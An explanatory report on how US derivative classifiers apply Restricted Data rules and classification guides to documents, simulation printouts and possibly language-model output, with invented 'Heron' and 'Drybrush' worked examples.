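# Derivative classification of simulation outputs and of text generated by models trained on nuclear weapons data

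## What is Restricted Data, and what does a derivative classifier decide?

Derivative classification means applying existing secrecy decisions to new documents. In the United States nuclear weapons program, a trained reviewer called a derivative classifier compares the contents of a report, drawing, email or computer file with written guidance, then decides whether it contains classified information and how to mark it. Other officials, not the reviewer, have already decided topic by topic what should be secret.

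Most of the information at stake is Restricted Data, the legal category for knowledge about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them. Reviewers developed derivative classification for documents that people wrote, at the speed people write. Computer simulations now produce much of the weapons laboratories' technical output, and a single run can produce more files than anyone will read. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write free-form prose on request about any subject in their training data. Whether derivative classification can cover that prose depends first on what the law protects and what a classifier is authorized to decide.

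### The definition

Congress created the category of Restricted Data (RD) in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act, which is still in force. The detailed rules are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the eCFR's online text of that part, defines RD as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act.

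The definition covers all information in those three subjects except what officials have removed from it, so a new fact can fall within it without anyone acting. Lawyers often call such information "born secret". Under Part 1045, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be RD until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination" about it. The director may well conclude that the information needs no protection. It is presumed secret in the meantime because a scientist can discover something before any official has heard of it, and nobody can take back a disclosure.

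The presumption applies even to computer output that no one has seen. If a program runs overnight and calculates a figure that fits the definition, the figure is presumptively RD before anyone opens the file.

Unlike Restricted Data, national security information, the category that covers most other government secrets, such as military plans and intelligence reports, is classified only because an official with "original classification authority" under Executive Order 13526 (2009) has determined that it needs protection. In Order 475.3 of February 2026, for instance, the Department of Energy (2026) listed among the powers of its intelligence director the authority to classify information at any of the three levels, and barred the director from delegating it. New information of this kind is unclassified until such an official classifies it, unless an earlier decision already covers it.

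A classification guide for national security information has to state how long the information stays classified. RD has no set duration, and Part 1045 rules out automatic declassification for documents that contain it. RD stays classified even after an unauthorized disclosure, although a sufficiently credible disclosure obliges a senior official to consider declassifying it. A person with access to RD who sees it in a newspaper or on a website must not confirm its accuracy or classification status, because confirmation could do more damage than the original leak. If that person copies the passage into a new document, the document needs a classification review. Text from the open internet can therefore still be RD and may not be safe to reuse.

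The definition also covers private work. If someone in the United States generates information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it as RD. The official must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, which need not reveal any details.

### Levels, categories, and the difference between information and matter

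Every piece of classified information has a level and a category. The level reflects how much harm disclosure would do. Top Secret is for information vital to national security whose release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage", and Secret is for information whose release could cause "serious damage". For Confidential, the lowest level, the test in Part 1045 is "undue risk to the common defense and security", a phrase from the nuclear statute.

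The category identifies the legal basis for the secrecy, and there are four:

- Restricted Data is the nuclear information in the definition above.
- Formerly Restricted Data is, despite its name, still classified: the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved it out of RD because it mainly concerns the military use of weapons.
- Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programs, and the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence have moved it out of RD so that intelligence agencies can work with it.
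- National Security Information is whatever officials have classified under the executive order.

A marking such as "Secret Restricted Data" combines a classification level, "Secret", with a category, "Restricted Data". A reader needs both because two documents at the same level can fall under different rules on who may see them and who may release them.

Part 1045 also distinguishes information from matter, and the rest of this report relies on that distinction. Information means "facts, data, or knowledge". Matter is whatever carries the information, including paper, electronic data in storage or in transit, and any other presentation of it in any physical form. For example, a measurement is information, and a spreadsheet, a graph and an email that contain it are three pieces of matter.

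The director of the Office of Classification decides whether information is Restricted Data (RD). A derivative classifier decides whether a particular piece of matter, such as a memo, "contains or reveals" information that is already classified. A classifier who marks a memo Secret Restricted Data has found information in it that had that status before the memo was written. A document can also reveal a secret without stating it, if a knowledgeable reader could work it out from the text.

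### From the statute to the stamp

The authority to mark a document as Restricted Data (RD) comes from Congress through the Atomic Energy Act, which defines the category and provides for its control. The procedures in Part 1045 implement the Act and bind any agency or person with access to RD, not only the Department of Energy. The Office of Classification issues guides under the regulation, some of them jointly with other agencies, and the department reviews each guide at least once every five years. A guide lists specific topics within a subject and states whether each is unclassified or classified at a particular level and in a particular category. The derivative classifier, who has training and usually a written appointment for particular subject areas, matches the document to these topics.

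Suppose the classification guide for an imaginary project called Heron says that the fact that Heron has painted panels is unclassified, but the number of painted panels is Secret Restricted Data. An engineer writes a memo about repainting all fourteen panels. The classifier finds the topic on the number of panels, marks the memo Secret Restricted Data, and records their own identity and the guide's short title and date on the front page. Anyone who doubts the marking can then trace it to the line in the guide that supports it. If the guide had no topic on panels and no already marked document settled the point, the classifier could not decide the answer and would have to refer the question up towards the director.

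Deciding that a document is unclassified takes the same review as deciding that it is classified. *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a staff notice from UCOR, a cleanup contractor at the department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, defines a classified subject area as any area for which classification guidance exists. Under the notice, a derivative classifier must review every new document in such an area, even if nothing in it turns out to be classified. The amount of reviewing therefore depends much more on how much material people or machines produce on a subject than on how much classified information it contains.

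### The rules in force in 2026

Two of the instruments in this chain came under revision during 2026.

On 29 May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a direct final rule that attached expiry dates to 28 parts of its regulations, including Part 1045. Agencies use direct final rules for changes they consider uncontroversial. Such a rule takes effect on a fixed date, here 13 July, unless significant objections arrive first. This one carried out an executive order of April 2025 under which energy regulations lapse unless the agency extends them. Most of the listed parts would have expired after one year. The Secretary gave Part 1045 and six others five years because they bear on protecting the department's people, facilities, materials and information. Part 1045 would have expired on 13 July 2031.

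Commenters objected, among other things, that the rule could let regulations lapse even if the department failed to hold the public consultations it had promised. The department withdrew the whole rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The rule therefore added no expiry date to Part 1045, and the eCFR text of 6 August 2026 has the same definitions as before.

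The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an identical proposal, remained pending after the withdrawal. As of July, the department had not announced a timetable for a final version. If it adopts the proposal unchanged, Part 1045 will expire five years after the new effective date unless the Secretary extends it, by up to five years at a time. A lapse would remove the procedures for appointing classifiers, marking documents and settling doubtful cases, but RD would still exist because the statute defines it.

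It is less clear whether DOE Order 475.2B is still in force. The order, the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), is the internal directive on how the department and its contractors run their classification programs. It binds contractors because any contract that may generate classified information has to include its requirements. The department's catalogue of directives lists the order as current, but the latest date in that entry is October 2014. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reports that the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in August 2026 to lighten the administrative load on its laboratories, but it doesn't list their titles.

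The evidence from that overhaul does not establish whether the Department of Energy cancelled Order 475.2B. A new general security order, the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), dates from 5 August. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the list of directives that bind a physics laboratory near Chicago, shows that this order was added on 18 August and several older security orders were removed the same day. Order 475.2B is not on the list, either as current or as removed, but Fermilab does open research and would have little use for it. Another order of 5 August, the department's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), cancels its 2011 predecessor and includes a clause under which cancelling a directive does not by itself end a contractor's obligation to comply with it. If the department did cancel Order 475.2B, Part 1045 would still apply in full, and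 a similar clause would leave existing contracts unchanged until someone amended them.

### Where the presumptions divide computation

When the Office of Classification considers a new question, it starts from the presumptions in section 1045.80 of the regulation, which lists subject areas that officials generally presume to be RD and others that they generally presume to be unclassified. The table shows side by side several that bear directly on what computers calculate.

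| Subject | Presumed to be RD | Presumed to be unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying science | No general entry | Mathematics, chemistry, theoretical and experimental physics, engineering, materials science |
| Behavior of materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are principally useful only for weapon design and analysis | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
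| Devices | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | The fact that weapons use certain safety features |
| Performance | Yields and capabilities of specific weapons, as they relate to military use | Generic weapons effects; the fact, time, place and broad yield range of US tests |
| Production of nuclear material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions of processes and how they operate |

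Here, "generally" means as a rule, but not in every case, so a new result in one of these areas is not automatically classified or unclassified. Anyone who argues against the presumption has to explain why the result should be an exception.

A simulation can combine unclassified information with RD. The numerical method for solving its equations is mathematics, and a table of how a metal behaves at room temperature is ordinary materials science. If the table is extended to the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, it may become RD, but only if the new entries are principally useful for weapons work. Data that planetary scientists or astronomers also need would not be presumed to be RD. A single file can therefore contain both kinds of information, and neither the academic discipline nor the file format shows which parts are RD.

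These presumptions guide the officials who decide whether information is classified. A derivative classifier reviewing a document still needs a guide topic or another approved source, and cannot clear the document just because it looks like basic physics.

### Two kinds of machine output

A weapons simulation is a program that solves the equations of physics for an object too complicated to work out by hand. The United States has carried out no nuclear explosive test since 1992, and its laboratories rely heavily on such programs. The user supplies the object's shapes and materials, tables of material properties, the starting conditions, and numerical settings such as the length of a time step. The program divides the object into many small cells and calculates, one time step after another, how mass, momentum and energy pass between neighboring cells. It outputs the cells' density, temperature,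 pressure and velocity at chosen times, along with summary figures, plots and a log of the run. Programmers fix the layout in advance, so a column headed "temperature" holds temperatures in every run. The numbers change, and their sensitivity depends largely on the input. A program simulating a water pipe can produce files that have the same layout as those from a weapons calculation but contain nothing classified.

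A language model is a neural network that calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next after a given passage. Its calculations depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software runs a passage through the network, compares the prediction with the fragment that actually follows, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further training on sample answers and on scores for the model's own attempts makes its responses more useful. To answer a prompt, the program calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different wording each time. A laboratory that wants a model with weapons expertise can continue the training on classified reports, or it can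 leave the weights unchanged and have software place relevant reports in the prompt. After training, the weights don't contain the reports as readable files, but the model may still reproduce passages from them, restate them in new words, or combine facts from several of them. Generated text has no fixed columns, and any sentence can contain any fact. On a plain reading of Part 1045, each answer is a new piece of matter, and so is the file of weights if someone can extract RD from it.

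## How does a classifier apply a guide to a document?

*A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes the steps a classifier follows, in order, for an ordinary memo or report. The classifier checks that they are authorized to judge the subject, looks for information that belongs to other agencies, and finds the guide topics that match the text. They then set a level and category for the whole document and fill in the block that records who decided and on what basis.

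The handbook, dated February 2018, implements Order 475.2B, the Department of Energy's internal directive on classification. The department issued the present version of Part 1045 ten months later, so the regulation prevails wherever the handbook differs from it.

### Authority, and other agencies' information

A classifier's written appointment names the subject areas it covers, such as nuclear weapon design or gas centrifuges, and the organization whose documents the classifier may review. Under the order, the classifier cannot delegate this authority, and a colleague who fills in does not acquire it. If a document falls outside the appointment, the classifier passes it to another classifier or to the laboratory's Classification Officer.

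Classifiers must be appointed, but an appointment may not be enough. Sinkula tells them to turn down a document if they feel they lack the technical expertise for it, even when the subject is on their list. Much of the later work is judging what a knowledgeable reader could work out from a text, which a reviewer can't do without following the engineering.

A weapons report may also contain military plans, diplomatic information or a foreign government's secrets. Department of Energy guides do not necessarily cover these, so the classifier has to check whether a joint guide or another agency's guide applies. If the classifier has no approved guide for the material, the Classification Officer's staff help. When everything in the document belongs to the Department of Energy, the classifier uses the department's guides.

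### Matching the text to a topic

The Office of Classification publishes an index of its guides twice a year, and between editions it issues bulletins that interpret or extend particular guides. Classifiers must read each guide's introduction, which explains its scope and limits. At Los Alamos only derivative classifiers may hold the full guides. Other employees can see extracts that cover broad guidance and the reasons for classification, so an engineer usually has to ask a classifier whether a particular sentence is classified.

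A document can match a guide topic even if the wording differs. According to Sinkula, a document is classified if it contains information that "in substance, is the same" as information a guide lists as classified. In the Heron example, the words "fourteen panels" match the topic on the number of painted panels. So does a memo stating that the workshop used 28 liters of paint at two liters a panel, because anyone can do the division. The phrase "a dozen or so panels" is harder to judge because the topic does not mention approximate numbers, and two competent classifiers could reach different conclusions.

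These disagreements come mostly from broadly worded topics, which the Classification Officer's staff must interpret. Better drafting would help only up to a point, because guide writers cannot foresee every sentence in future reports, and a topic narrow enough to leave no doubt would apply to very few documents.

Sometimes two topics fit the same words. Suppose one Heron topic makes delivery schedules unclassified, another makes the location of the Heron store Confidential Restricted Data, and a schedule contains the entry "Monday, north shed". If one topic clearly describes the entry better, the classifier can use that one. If both describe it equally well, the classifier applies the more restrictive topic until the Classification Officer's staff clarify the point. They may decide that the less restrictive topic applies.

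Guides can also disagree because one is out of date, in which case the classifier uses the one with the latest date. The Department of Energy gives Classification Officers 60 days to pass new guidance to their classifiers, or less if the guidance raises the classification of something. A careful classifier may therefore apply an old guide for some weeks without knowing it.

A classified document can sometimes replace a guide. Part 1045 permits this only if the source document is portion marked, meaning that each paragraph or figure is marked with its own classification. Within the Department of Energy, the Classification Officer must also authorize the use of a source document for RD. But documents that contain RD don't have to be portion marked, so many of them can't be used as sources. In practice, classifiers still normally base their decisions on a guide.

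According to Sinkula, a classifier can also find information unclassified without a matching topic if the information has no technical or programmatic content, or if it is identical to something that a government agency has officially released as unclassified. A statement in a congressional hearing does not necessarily count as an official release.

### Use, inference and association

A classifier who only compared sentences with topics one at a time would miss a good deal. Sinkula therefore gives classifiers three questions to consider during a review:

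- **How do people use the information or item?** A list of drying temperatures is ordinary product data in a paint catalogue. The same list in a Heron file, with one line circled, may reveal a design choice.
- **What can a reader infer from the information and its context?** The context includes the title, the project name on the cover and the other figures on the page. An order for fourteen identical masking sheets means little until someone puts "Heron panels" in the subject line.
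- **Can the information form a classified association with other unclassified information?** The other information need not be in the same document. A classifier may have to think of what the laboratory has already published, or what an earlier memo said.

None of these questions has a mechanical answer. Sinkula does not specify how expert a reader the classifier should imagine or how far to search for related facts. The answers depend on what each classifier knows about the subject, which helps explain why the laboratory almost always appoints senior scientists and engineers to the role.

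### Association and compilation

An association arises when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement, or when classified facts combine into something more sensitive than any of them alone. Part 1045 allows a derivative classifier to classify a document on this basis. The order also requires the decision to rest on an existing guide topic, so a classifier who notices a worrying combination that no topic covers has to refer it.

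If a document is portion marked, every portion that contributes to the association gets the association's marking, even if it would be unclassified by itself. Associations often form in email threads. One person sends an unclassified message, another adds an unclassified comment, and the two together reveal classified information that neither contains alone.

Sinkula states a corollary called the "Keystone Principle," under which nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. Without it, an author could put half of an association in one memo and half in another, and both would pass review. The principle is easy to apply to an author who splits a classified whole, but it is much less clear what to do when two people, unaware of each other, each write a memo that contains one half. Each memo is unclassified under the guide, and a classifier who sees only one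 may be unable to tell whether anyone divided classified information.

In a compilation, a large number of unclassified items, often similar, may become classified together because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the set is complete. One paint invoice from the Heron workshop reveals almost nothing, but ten years of invoices sorted by project might let a reader estimate how much of each thing the workshop has built.

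A derivative classifier may classify a compilation only if a guide topic covers it. If no topic does, the director of the Office of Classification decides whether the compilation is RD. This rule is tighter than the one for associations, likely in part because an association produces a particular statement that a classifier can compare with a topic, while the added value of a large collection is a matter of degree.

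A document classified as a compilation must not have portion markings, and it must carry a warning against using it as a source document. Otherwise, someone could copy a harmless invoice from the collection and mark it Secret because the collection is Secret.

### Level, category and the authority block

After matching each piece of information to the guide, the classifier combines the results. The document takes the highest level and the highest category found anywhere in it, even if these come from different places. For this purpose, Restricted Data ranks above Formerly Restricted Data, which ranks above National Security Information. Sinkula gives the example of a document that contains Secret National Security Information and Confidential Restricted Data. The classifier marks it Secret Restricted Data, although no single item in it is both Secret and Restricted Data.

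The classifier also makes this decision for the title and any abstract. Nearly all titles should be unclassified, because people copy them into mail logs and databases. The body of an RD document often has no portion markings, and without them a reader may be unable to tell which sentence made the document Secret.

The classification authority block on the front page identifies the classifier and the guide. If the classifier used several guides, the block may list "Multiple Sources", with a list of them attached. For RD, the block either omits the declassification line or marks it as not applicable. The required entries do not include the topic, so a reader tracing a marking back to a line in the guide may have to ask the classifier which line they used.

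A classifier who finds that a document is unclassified tells the author, and the document needs no classifier's marking. Sinkula encourages classifiers to keep records of what they have reviewed but does not require it. The document's circulation may still be restricted, because some unclassified nuclear information is legally controlled, and a classifier must hold a further appointment to identify it. A document in a classified subject area must also go to the Classification Officer, or to someone with specific authority for such reviews, before public release.

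### When the guide has no topic

Information is not unclassified just because the guide has no topic for it. Sinkula says this explicitly, and it fits the presumption that new nuclear information is RD. The classifier may not infer a classification from a neighboring topic. Under the handbook, classifiers may not assign a level or category to information that no guidance covers.

A classifier whose guides do not cover the information asks the Classification Officer, who may know of another guide or bulletin. If that fails, the officer refers the question to a counterpart at the department's field office. If no current guidance exists, the order allows the use of an unclassified topic in a cancelled guide to show that the information is not classified, but it does not allow similar use of a classified topic. At Los Alamos, only the Classification Officer may keep old guides, so the classifier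 has to ask the officer for them.

If nobody finds any guidance, the document goes to the director of the Office of Classification. According to the eCFR text of Part 1045, the director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the director makes an initial determination and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. The regulation sets no deadline for the stages before the document reaches the director.

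Until an answer comes, everyone who holds the document must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data. The order requires protection at the highest level the information might have, which could be Top Secret.

In an initial determination, the director considers whether keeping the information secret would benefit the country. New information can be Restricted Data (RD) only if it falls within the statutory definition and its release is reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The director first checks that the information isn't being classified for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding an administrative error, avoiding embarrassment or restraining competition, and then considers the presumptions for different subject areas.

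After that come seven criteria. Four concern possible harm:

- helping an adversary to counter or endanger US weapons;
- helping other countries to develop nuclear weapons or produce the materials for them;
- helping terrorists to do so;
- damaging foreign relations.

The other three can count in favor of openness. The information may be so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system look foolish. Publication may benefit the public, such as through education or economic growth. Publication may also make a government program cheaper to run or easier for the public to accept.

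A classifier who is unsure must protect the document, but a director who still has significant doubt about the need for secrecy cannot classify the information. This arrangement makes sense as long as the director receives a manageable number of questions, because the precaution is then temporary. Where appropriate, the director's decision goes into a guide, so the next classifier with the same question has a topic to use.

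### A worked example

Suppose the Heron guide has four topics on paint, all invented:

| Topic | Information | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fact that Heron has painted panels | Unclassified |
| 2 | The number of painted panels | Secret Restricted Data |
| 3 | The names of paints that the workshop stocks | Unclassified |
| 4 | The association of a named paint with Heron | Confidential Restricted Data |

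An engineer submits this paragraph for review:

> The workshop has repainted all fourteen Heron panels. It stocks only one paint, Marlin Gray. The panels took nine days to dry.

"Fourteen" clearly matches topic 2, so the paragraph is at least Secret Restricted Data. Without the number, the first sentence would reveal only that Heron has painted panels, which is unclassified under topic 1.

The second sentence is unclassified under topic 3 if it stands alone. But a reader who also has the first sentence can infer that the Heron panels are painted in Marlin Gray, because the workshop had no other paint. Neither sentence states this association, which is Confidential Restricted Data under topic 4. A reviewer who checked each sentence separately would have missed it.

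No topic covers drying times, so the classifier first has to consider whether nine days reveals something that a topic does cover. If Marlin Gray is the only paint on the market that dries so slowly, an expert could identify it from the third sentence, and topic 4 applies again. If dozens of paints take nine days, the sentence doesn't reveal which paint it is, and the classifier has found a gap in the guide. A classifier who knows little about paint could easily choose the wrong answer.

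If it is a gap, the classifier refers the question of drying times upward. The paragraph as a whole is still Secret Restricted Data because of the number, and the authority block cites the Heron guide. The referral makes little difference to how anyone handles the memo, which already needs Secret protection.

The drying time matters much more if the engineer also wants an unclassified version for an outside contractor. While a document is still new, its author may write such a version by deleting the classified information, and a classifier then checks what is left. The engineer deletes "all fourteen" and the sentence about Marlin Gray, leaving only that the workshop has repainted the Heron panels and that they took nine days to dry. The drying time is now the only obstacle. The engineer can wait for the director's decision on it, which may take three months or more, or delete that sentence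 too. The engineer cannot send the contractor the Marlin Gray sentence in a separate note, because that would split the classified association into two unclassified halves.

### Errors and disagreements

A classifier may read an ambiguous topic one way and later learn that the Classification Officer reads it another way. Under the order, the classifier faces no penalty if the document was within their authority and the decision rested on a reasonable interpretation of the guidance. At Los Alamos, according to Sinkula, the officer's staff may overrule the decision, but they do not issue a security infraction (a formal finding that someone broke the rules), because the classifier followed the proper procedure. Someone who cleared the phrase "a dozen or so panels" after consulting the guide would probably be safe, but might not be if they had never opened it.

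Knowing, willful or negligent misclassification carries much heavier penalties. The Department of Energy's examples are classifying without authority, going beyond the authority granted, and failing to obtain a required review. The classifier may lose the appointment, and the sanctions in Part 1045 range from a reprimand to criminal penalties. Marking a document too high also counts as misclassification. Sinkula's example is calling something Secret Restricted Data when it is Confidential.

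A marking that is too high is harder to correct than one that is too low, so it is likely to last longer. One derivative classifier can raise a document's marking after a single review. The order requires a derivative declassifier, an official with a separate appointment, to lower the document's level. Declassifying the document requires two reviewers, at least one of them a derivative declassifier. At Los Alamos, only analysts on the Classification Officer's staff hold that appointment.

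Raising a document's marking does not retrieve existing copies, so the classifier has to notify the document's originator or custodian, who must tell everyone known to hold a copy. If a copy went to someone without the right clearance, the classifier must alert the laboratory's security incident team and must not contact that person.

The department also expects employees to challenge any classification they believe is wrong, and forbids retaliation against those who do. Most challenges start as a conversation with the classifier. Employees can write to the director of the Office of Classification if that conversation doesn't satisfy them, or at any time without talking to the classifier first. The director must respond within 60 days.

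Challenges are better at exposing overclassification than at exposing classified information that was missed, because readers have little reason to question an unmarked document. Each Classification Officer must therefore recheck a representative sample of the organization's classified documents every year, and a comparable number of unclassified documents from classified subject areas, and report the errors by type.

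## When must the output of a classified simulation be reviewed?

Order 475.2B has a separate rule for computer output. A derivative classifier must review anything that someone prints from a classified computer system, unless the page meets one of four conditions. The Department of Energy lists them in Attachment 4 of the order, at paragraph 1.a.(6):

- The page is a final document that a classifier has already reviewed, and it has the right markings.
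- The page is a working paper, which means unreviewed or unfinished matter, and its marking shows the highest level and category it might contain.
- The page is a working paper with a system-high marking, which is the highest level and category of information held on the system that produced it.
- The page comes from a program with consistent output, and the Classification Officer has determined that this output always has the same level and category, or is always unclassified.

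The rule adds little to the usual procedure for an ordinary memo, but it matters more for simulations because a program can print the same form thousands of times with different numbers. Marking a page as a working paper only postpones the review. A new page can become final without a classifier reading it only under the consistent-output exception.

### What the consistent-output exception requires

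Before a laboratory can use the exception, someone has to verify that the program produces consistent output, and the Classification Officer has to determine how that output is classified. Once the officer has documented the determination, it covers every printout that uses the reviewed "fields or elements". A derivative classifier could review the same printouts one at a time but cannot make this determination, probably because an error in it would affect every page the program prints rather than just one.

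The order does not specify who verifies the program or how, what counts as a field, or how long a determination lasts. A field is presumably one labelled item in a fixed layout, such as a column headed "air temperature".

The exception depends on fields because a guide topic covers a kind of information, not a particular value. The Heron topic on the number of painted panels applies whether there are four panels or forty. If a field can hold only one kind of information, the officer can match it to a topic once, and the match also holds for values calculated later. The officer must still check the fields together for classified associations.

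This reasoning fails if the classification depends on the input. A general-purpose program that simulates both water pipes and weapon components has output that is sometimes unclassified and sometimes Secret. In its two-page staff guide, *Getting Started with Classified* (2023), Sandia National Laboratories warns that something unclassified for one technology may be classified in other circumstances, and tells staff to choose a classifier trained in the relevant technology. For a general-purpose program, an officer could limit the determination to one project and a fixed range of inputs.

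Free text causes a similar problem. In many programs, the user types a title for each run and the program prints it at the top of every page. The title could contain anything, so the officer would have to exclude such pages or ask the programmers to replace the title with a number. Verification should also cover failed runs, because a program that crashes may print part of the computer's memory.

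If programmers add or revise a field, the order requires a new classification review. A new field may contain classified information or reveal it in combination with an existing field. A revised field may give a more precise number that rounding had hidden. The order mentions no other reason for a new review, although a new guide, a new project or a new table of material properties could also change the classification. A careful officer would state in the determination that it may not hold after any of these changes.

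### The rule in Part 1045

The regulation's rule on computer output, in section 1045.145 of the eCFR text, is broader than the order's. It refers to "output", while the order refers to "printed output", and it has no exception for consistent output. Output from a classified system needs no additional review if it is a properly marked working paper, or a properly marked final product that someone with authority has reviewed. All other output needs a review.

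This difference in wording probably matters less than it seems to. In the preamble to its December 2018 final rule, the source of the eCFR text, the department said it added the section to address "matter printed from an IT system". Unprinted files are still matter, and section 1045.125 requires anyone who holds matter that may contain Restricted Data (RD) to protect it as a working paper until a classifier reviews it.

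In 2018, the department also tightened the duty to seek a review. Before then, people had to submit something only if they believed it might contain RD. The department dropped that test because a holder's belief "may be unreliable". The test was particularly unsuited to simulation output, because nobody has a belief about what an unopened file contains.

The regulation's omission of the consistent-output exception is harder to explain. The department probably meant to keep the exception, although on a strict reading the 2018 regulation overrides the 2014 order and every final printout needs its own review. The regulation's preamble states that the changes "do not significantly impact current practices", and an officer who has reviewed every field in advance has arguably reviewed every page that uses them. Section 1045.20 also lets an agency ask the director of the Office of Classification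 to approve an alternative procedure. But the exception appears only in the order, so if the department cancelled Order 475.2B in 2026, a laboratory could rely on the exception only where its contract or a newer directive preserved it.

The last sentence of section 1045.145 almost certainly contains a drafting error. It requires a review "in accordance with § 1045.30", but section 1045.30 only defines terms. The review process is in section 1045.125. The same reference appears in the 2018 Federal Register text, so it isn't a copying error in the online version. The department amended other sections of Part 1045 in 2023 without correcting the error.

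The drafters may have dropped a digit and meant section 1045.130, which sets out how a classifier reaches a decision about matter that contains RD. The same error seems to occur in section 1045.140(e)(4), which refers readers to "§ 1045.40" for the contents of the authority block, although they are in section 1045.140. The drafters may instead have carried over the numbering of the previous regulation, in which the subpart on reviewing documents began at section 1045.30 and the rules on markings were in section 1045.40.

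The error has little practical effect. Section 1045.125 independently requires a derivative classifier to review matter that may contain RD, and section 1045.130 requires the classifier to use a guide or another approved source.

### The life of a working paper

An engineer does not have to be a derivative classifier to mark a working paper. Under section 1045.140(c), the engineer dates it, writes "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front cover, and puts the highest potential classification level and category at the top and bottom of every page. The paper must then be protected as marked, but it does not need the legal warning that appears on the front of finished RD documents.

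The engineer has to choose the highest potential marking based on what the page might contain. Secret is a reasonable starting point. In 2018 the department raised the minimum protection for matter awaiting the director's decision from Confidential to Secret, reasoning that most RD is Secret.

System-high marking requires much less judgment, and Sandia National Laboratories tells staff to use it when they are unsure. Sandia defines "System High" as the highest level and category for which the system is approved, whereas the order refers to the highest classification of the information actually held on the system. Sandia's definition is at least as strict and is easier to apply, because users can find out what a system is approved for but are unlikely to know what everyone else has stored on it.

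A system-high marking is a precaution and does not mean that anyone has found classified information. Even a lunch menu printed from a Secret Restricted Data system gets that marking if no one has reviewed it. Staff can correct the marking once a derivative classifier has reviewed the page.

A working paper needs a classifier's review, and the markings of a final document, as soon as someone does any of the following:

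- releases it outside the "originating activity";
- keeps it for more than 180 days after its creation or last change;
- files it permanently.

The originating activity is the work of developing a particular piece of matter. Under Part 1045, it includes development within an organization, within a working group or between individuals, as well as sending a draft for classification review. Two engineers at different laboratories who are writing a report together can therefore exchange drafts as working papers. Sending the draft to a manager who has no part in writing it is probably a release, even if the manager works in the next office.

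The 180 days start again whenever someone changes the document, so a report revised every few months can remain a working paper for years. But nobody normally edits a results file after the run finishes. On a plain reading of the regulation, a laboratory that keeps the file for later comparison must therefore have a classifier review it after 180 days, even if the file never leaves the classified system. If the laboratory puts the file in a permanent archive, it must have the file reviewed immediately.

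Part 1045 has no separate time limit for large collections of data files, but it is more flexible about how they are marked. Flash drives and other special formats need the standard markings only "to the extent practicable", as long as both the person holding the device and anyone who opens the file can tell that it contains RD.

A printout covered by a consistent-output determination avoids the 180-day limit because it can be a final document from the start.

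### A worked example with twelve fields

Suppose an imaginary program called Drybrush calculates how paint dries on a Heron panel. It runs on a system approved for Secret Restricted Data, which also holds the number of panels. After each run, the program prints one page with twelve fields:

| Part of the page | Fields |
|---|---|
| Run details | Run number, date, program version, length of time step |
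| Drying room | Air temperature, humidity, air speed |
| Paint | Coat thickness, liters of paint per panel |
| Results | Drying time in whole days, solvent remaining, surface hardness |

Suppose also that the director has settled the earlier question about drying times, and the Heron guide now has a fifth topic. Under this topic, the settings, conditions and results of drying calculations for a single panel, including the amount of paint on it, are unclassified. The number of panels is still Secret Restricted Data, and the association of a named paint with Heron is still Confidential Restricted Data.

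An engineer runs Drybrush on Monday and prints the page. If none of the order's exceptions applies, a derivative classifier reads the page, matches it to the fifth topic and finds it unclassified. On Tuesday the engineer changes the humidity and prints a new page. The new page needs its own review, even though only a few numbers differ.

If the engineer needs the pages only for a week or two, treating them as working papers is easier. An engineer who thinks the results might identify the paint could mark the pages Confidential Restricted Data, while one who isn't sure would use the system-high marking, Secret Restricted Data. Either way, the pages need classified protection even though they contain nothing classified, and the engineer must destroy them or get a review within the 180 days.

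The engineer could also include Monday's page in a report. Once a classifier has reviewed the report and it has the right final markings, people can print more copies without another review.

To use the consistent-output exception, the programmers show that Drybrush prints only these twelve fields, even when a run fails, and that it always rounds the drying time to whole days. The Classification Officer compares the fields with the guide and checks whether any drying time the program can produce would identify the paint. The officer finds that dozens of paints match each one and documents a determination that the page is consistently unclassified. Engineers can then print it without a review.

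If the programmers add a field for the total amount of paint used, in liters, the review has to cover all thirteen fields together. The total might be harmless by itself, but the page already shows the amount per panel, and dividing the total by that amount gives the number of panels. An officer who looked only at the new field could miss this. The review may well produce a new determination that the page is consistently Secret Restricted Data.

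Suppose the programmers replace the total with the drying time in hours and minutes. The page still has twelve fields with the same headings. But if Marlin Gray is the only paint that takes exactly that long to dry, the page now reveals which paint is on the Heron panels, so it is Confidential Restricted Data.

An engineer plots drying time against humidity for forty runs. The officer's determination arguably covers the plot, because it extends to all printed output that uses the reviewed fields, and both axes are reviewed fields. But if the program plots unrounded values, a reader could measure the plot to recover the hours that the printed page leaves out. The forty points might also form a curve that is characteristic of one paint, even though no single page would identify it. The order does not define "elements", and a cautious reading would treat each new type of plot as an element that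 needs its own review.

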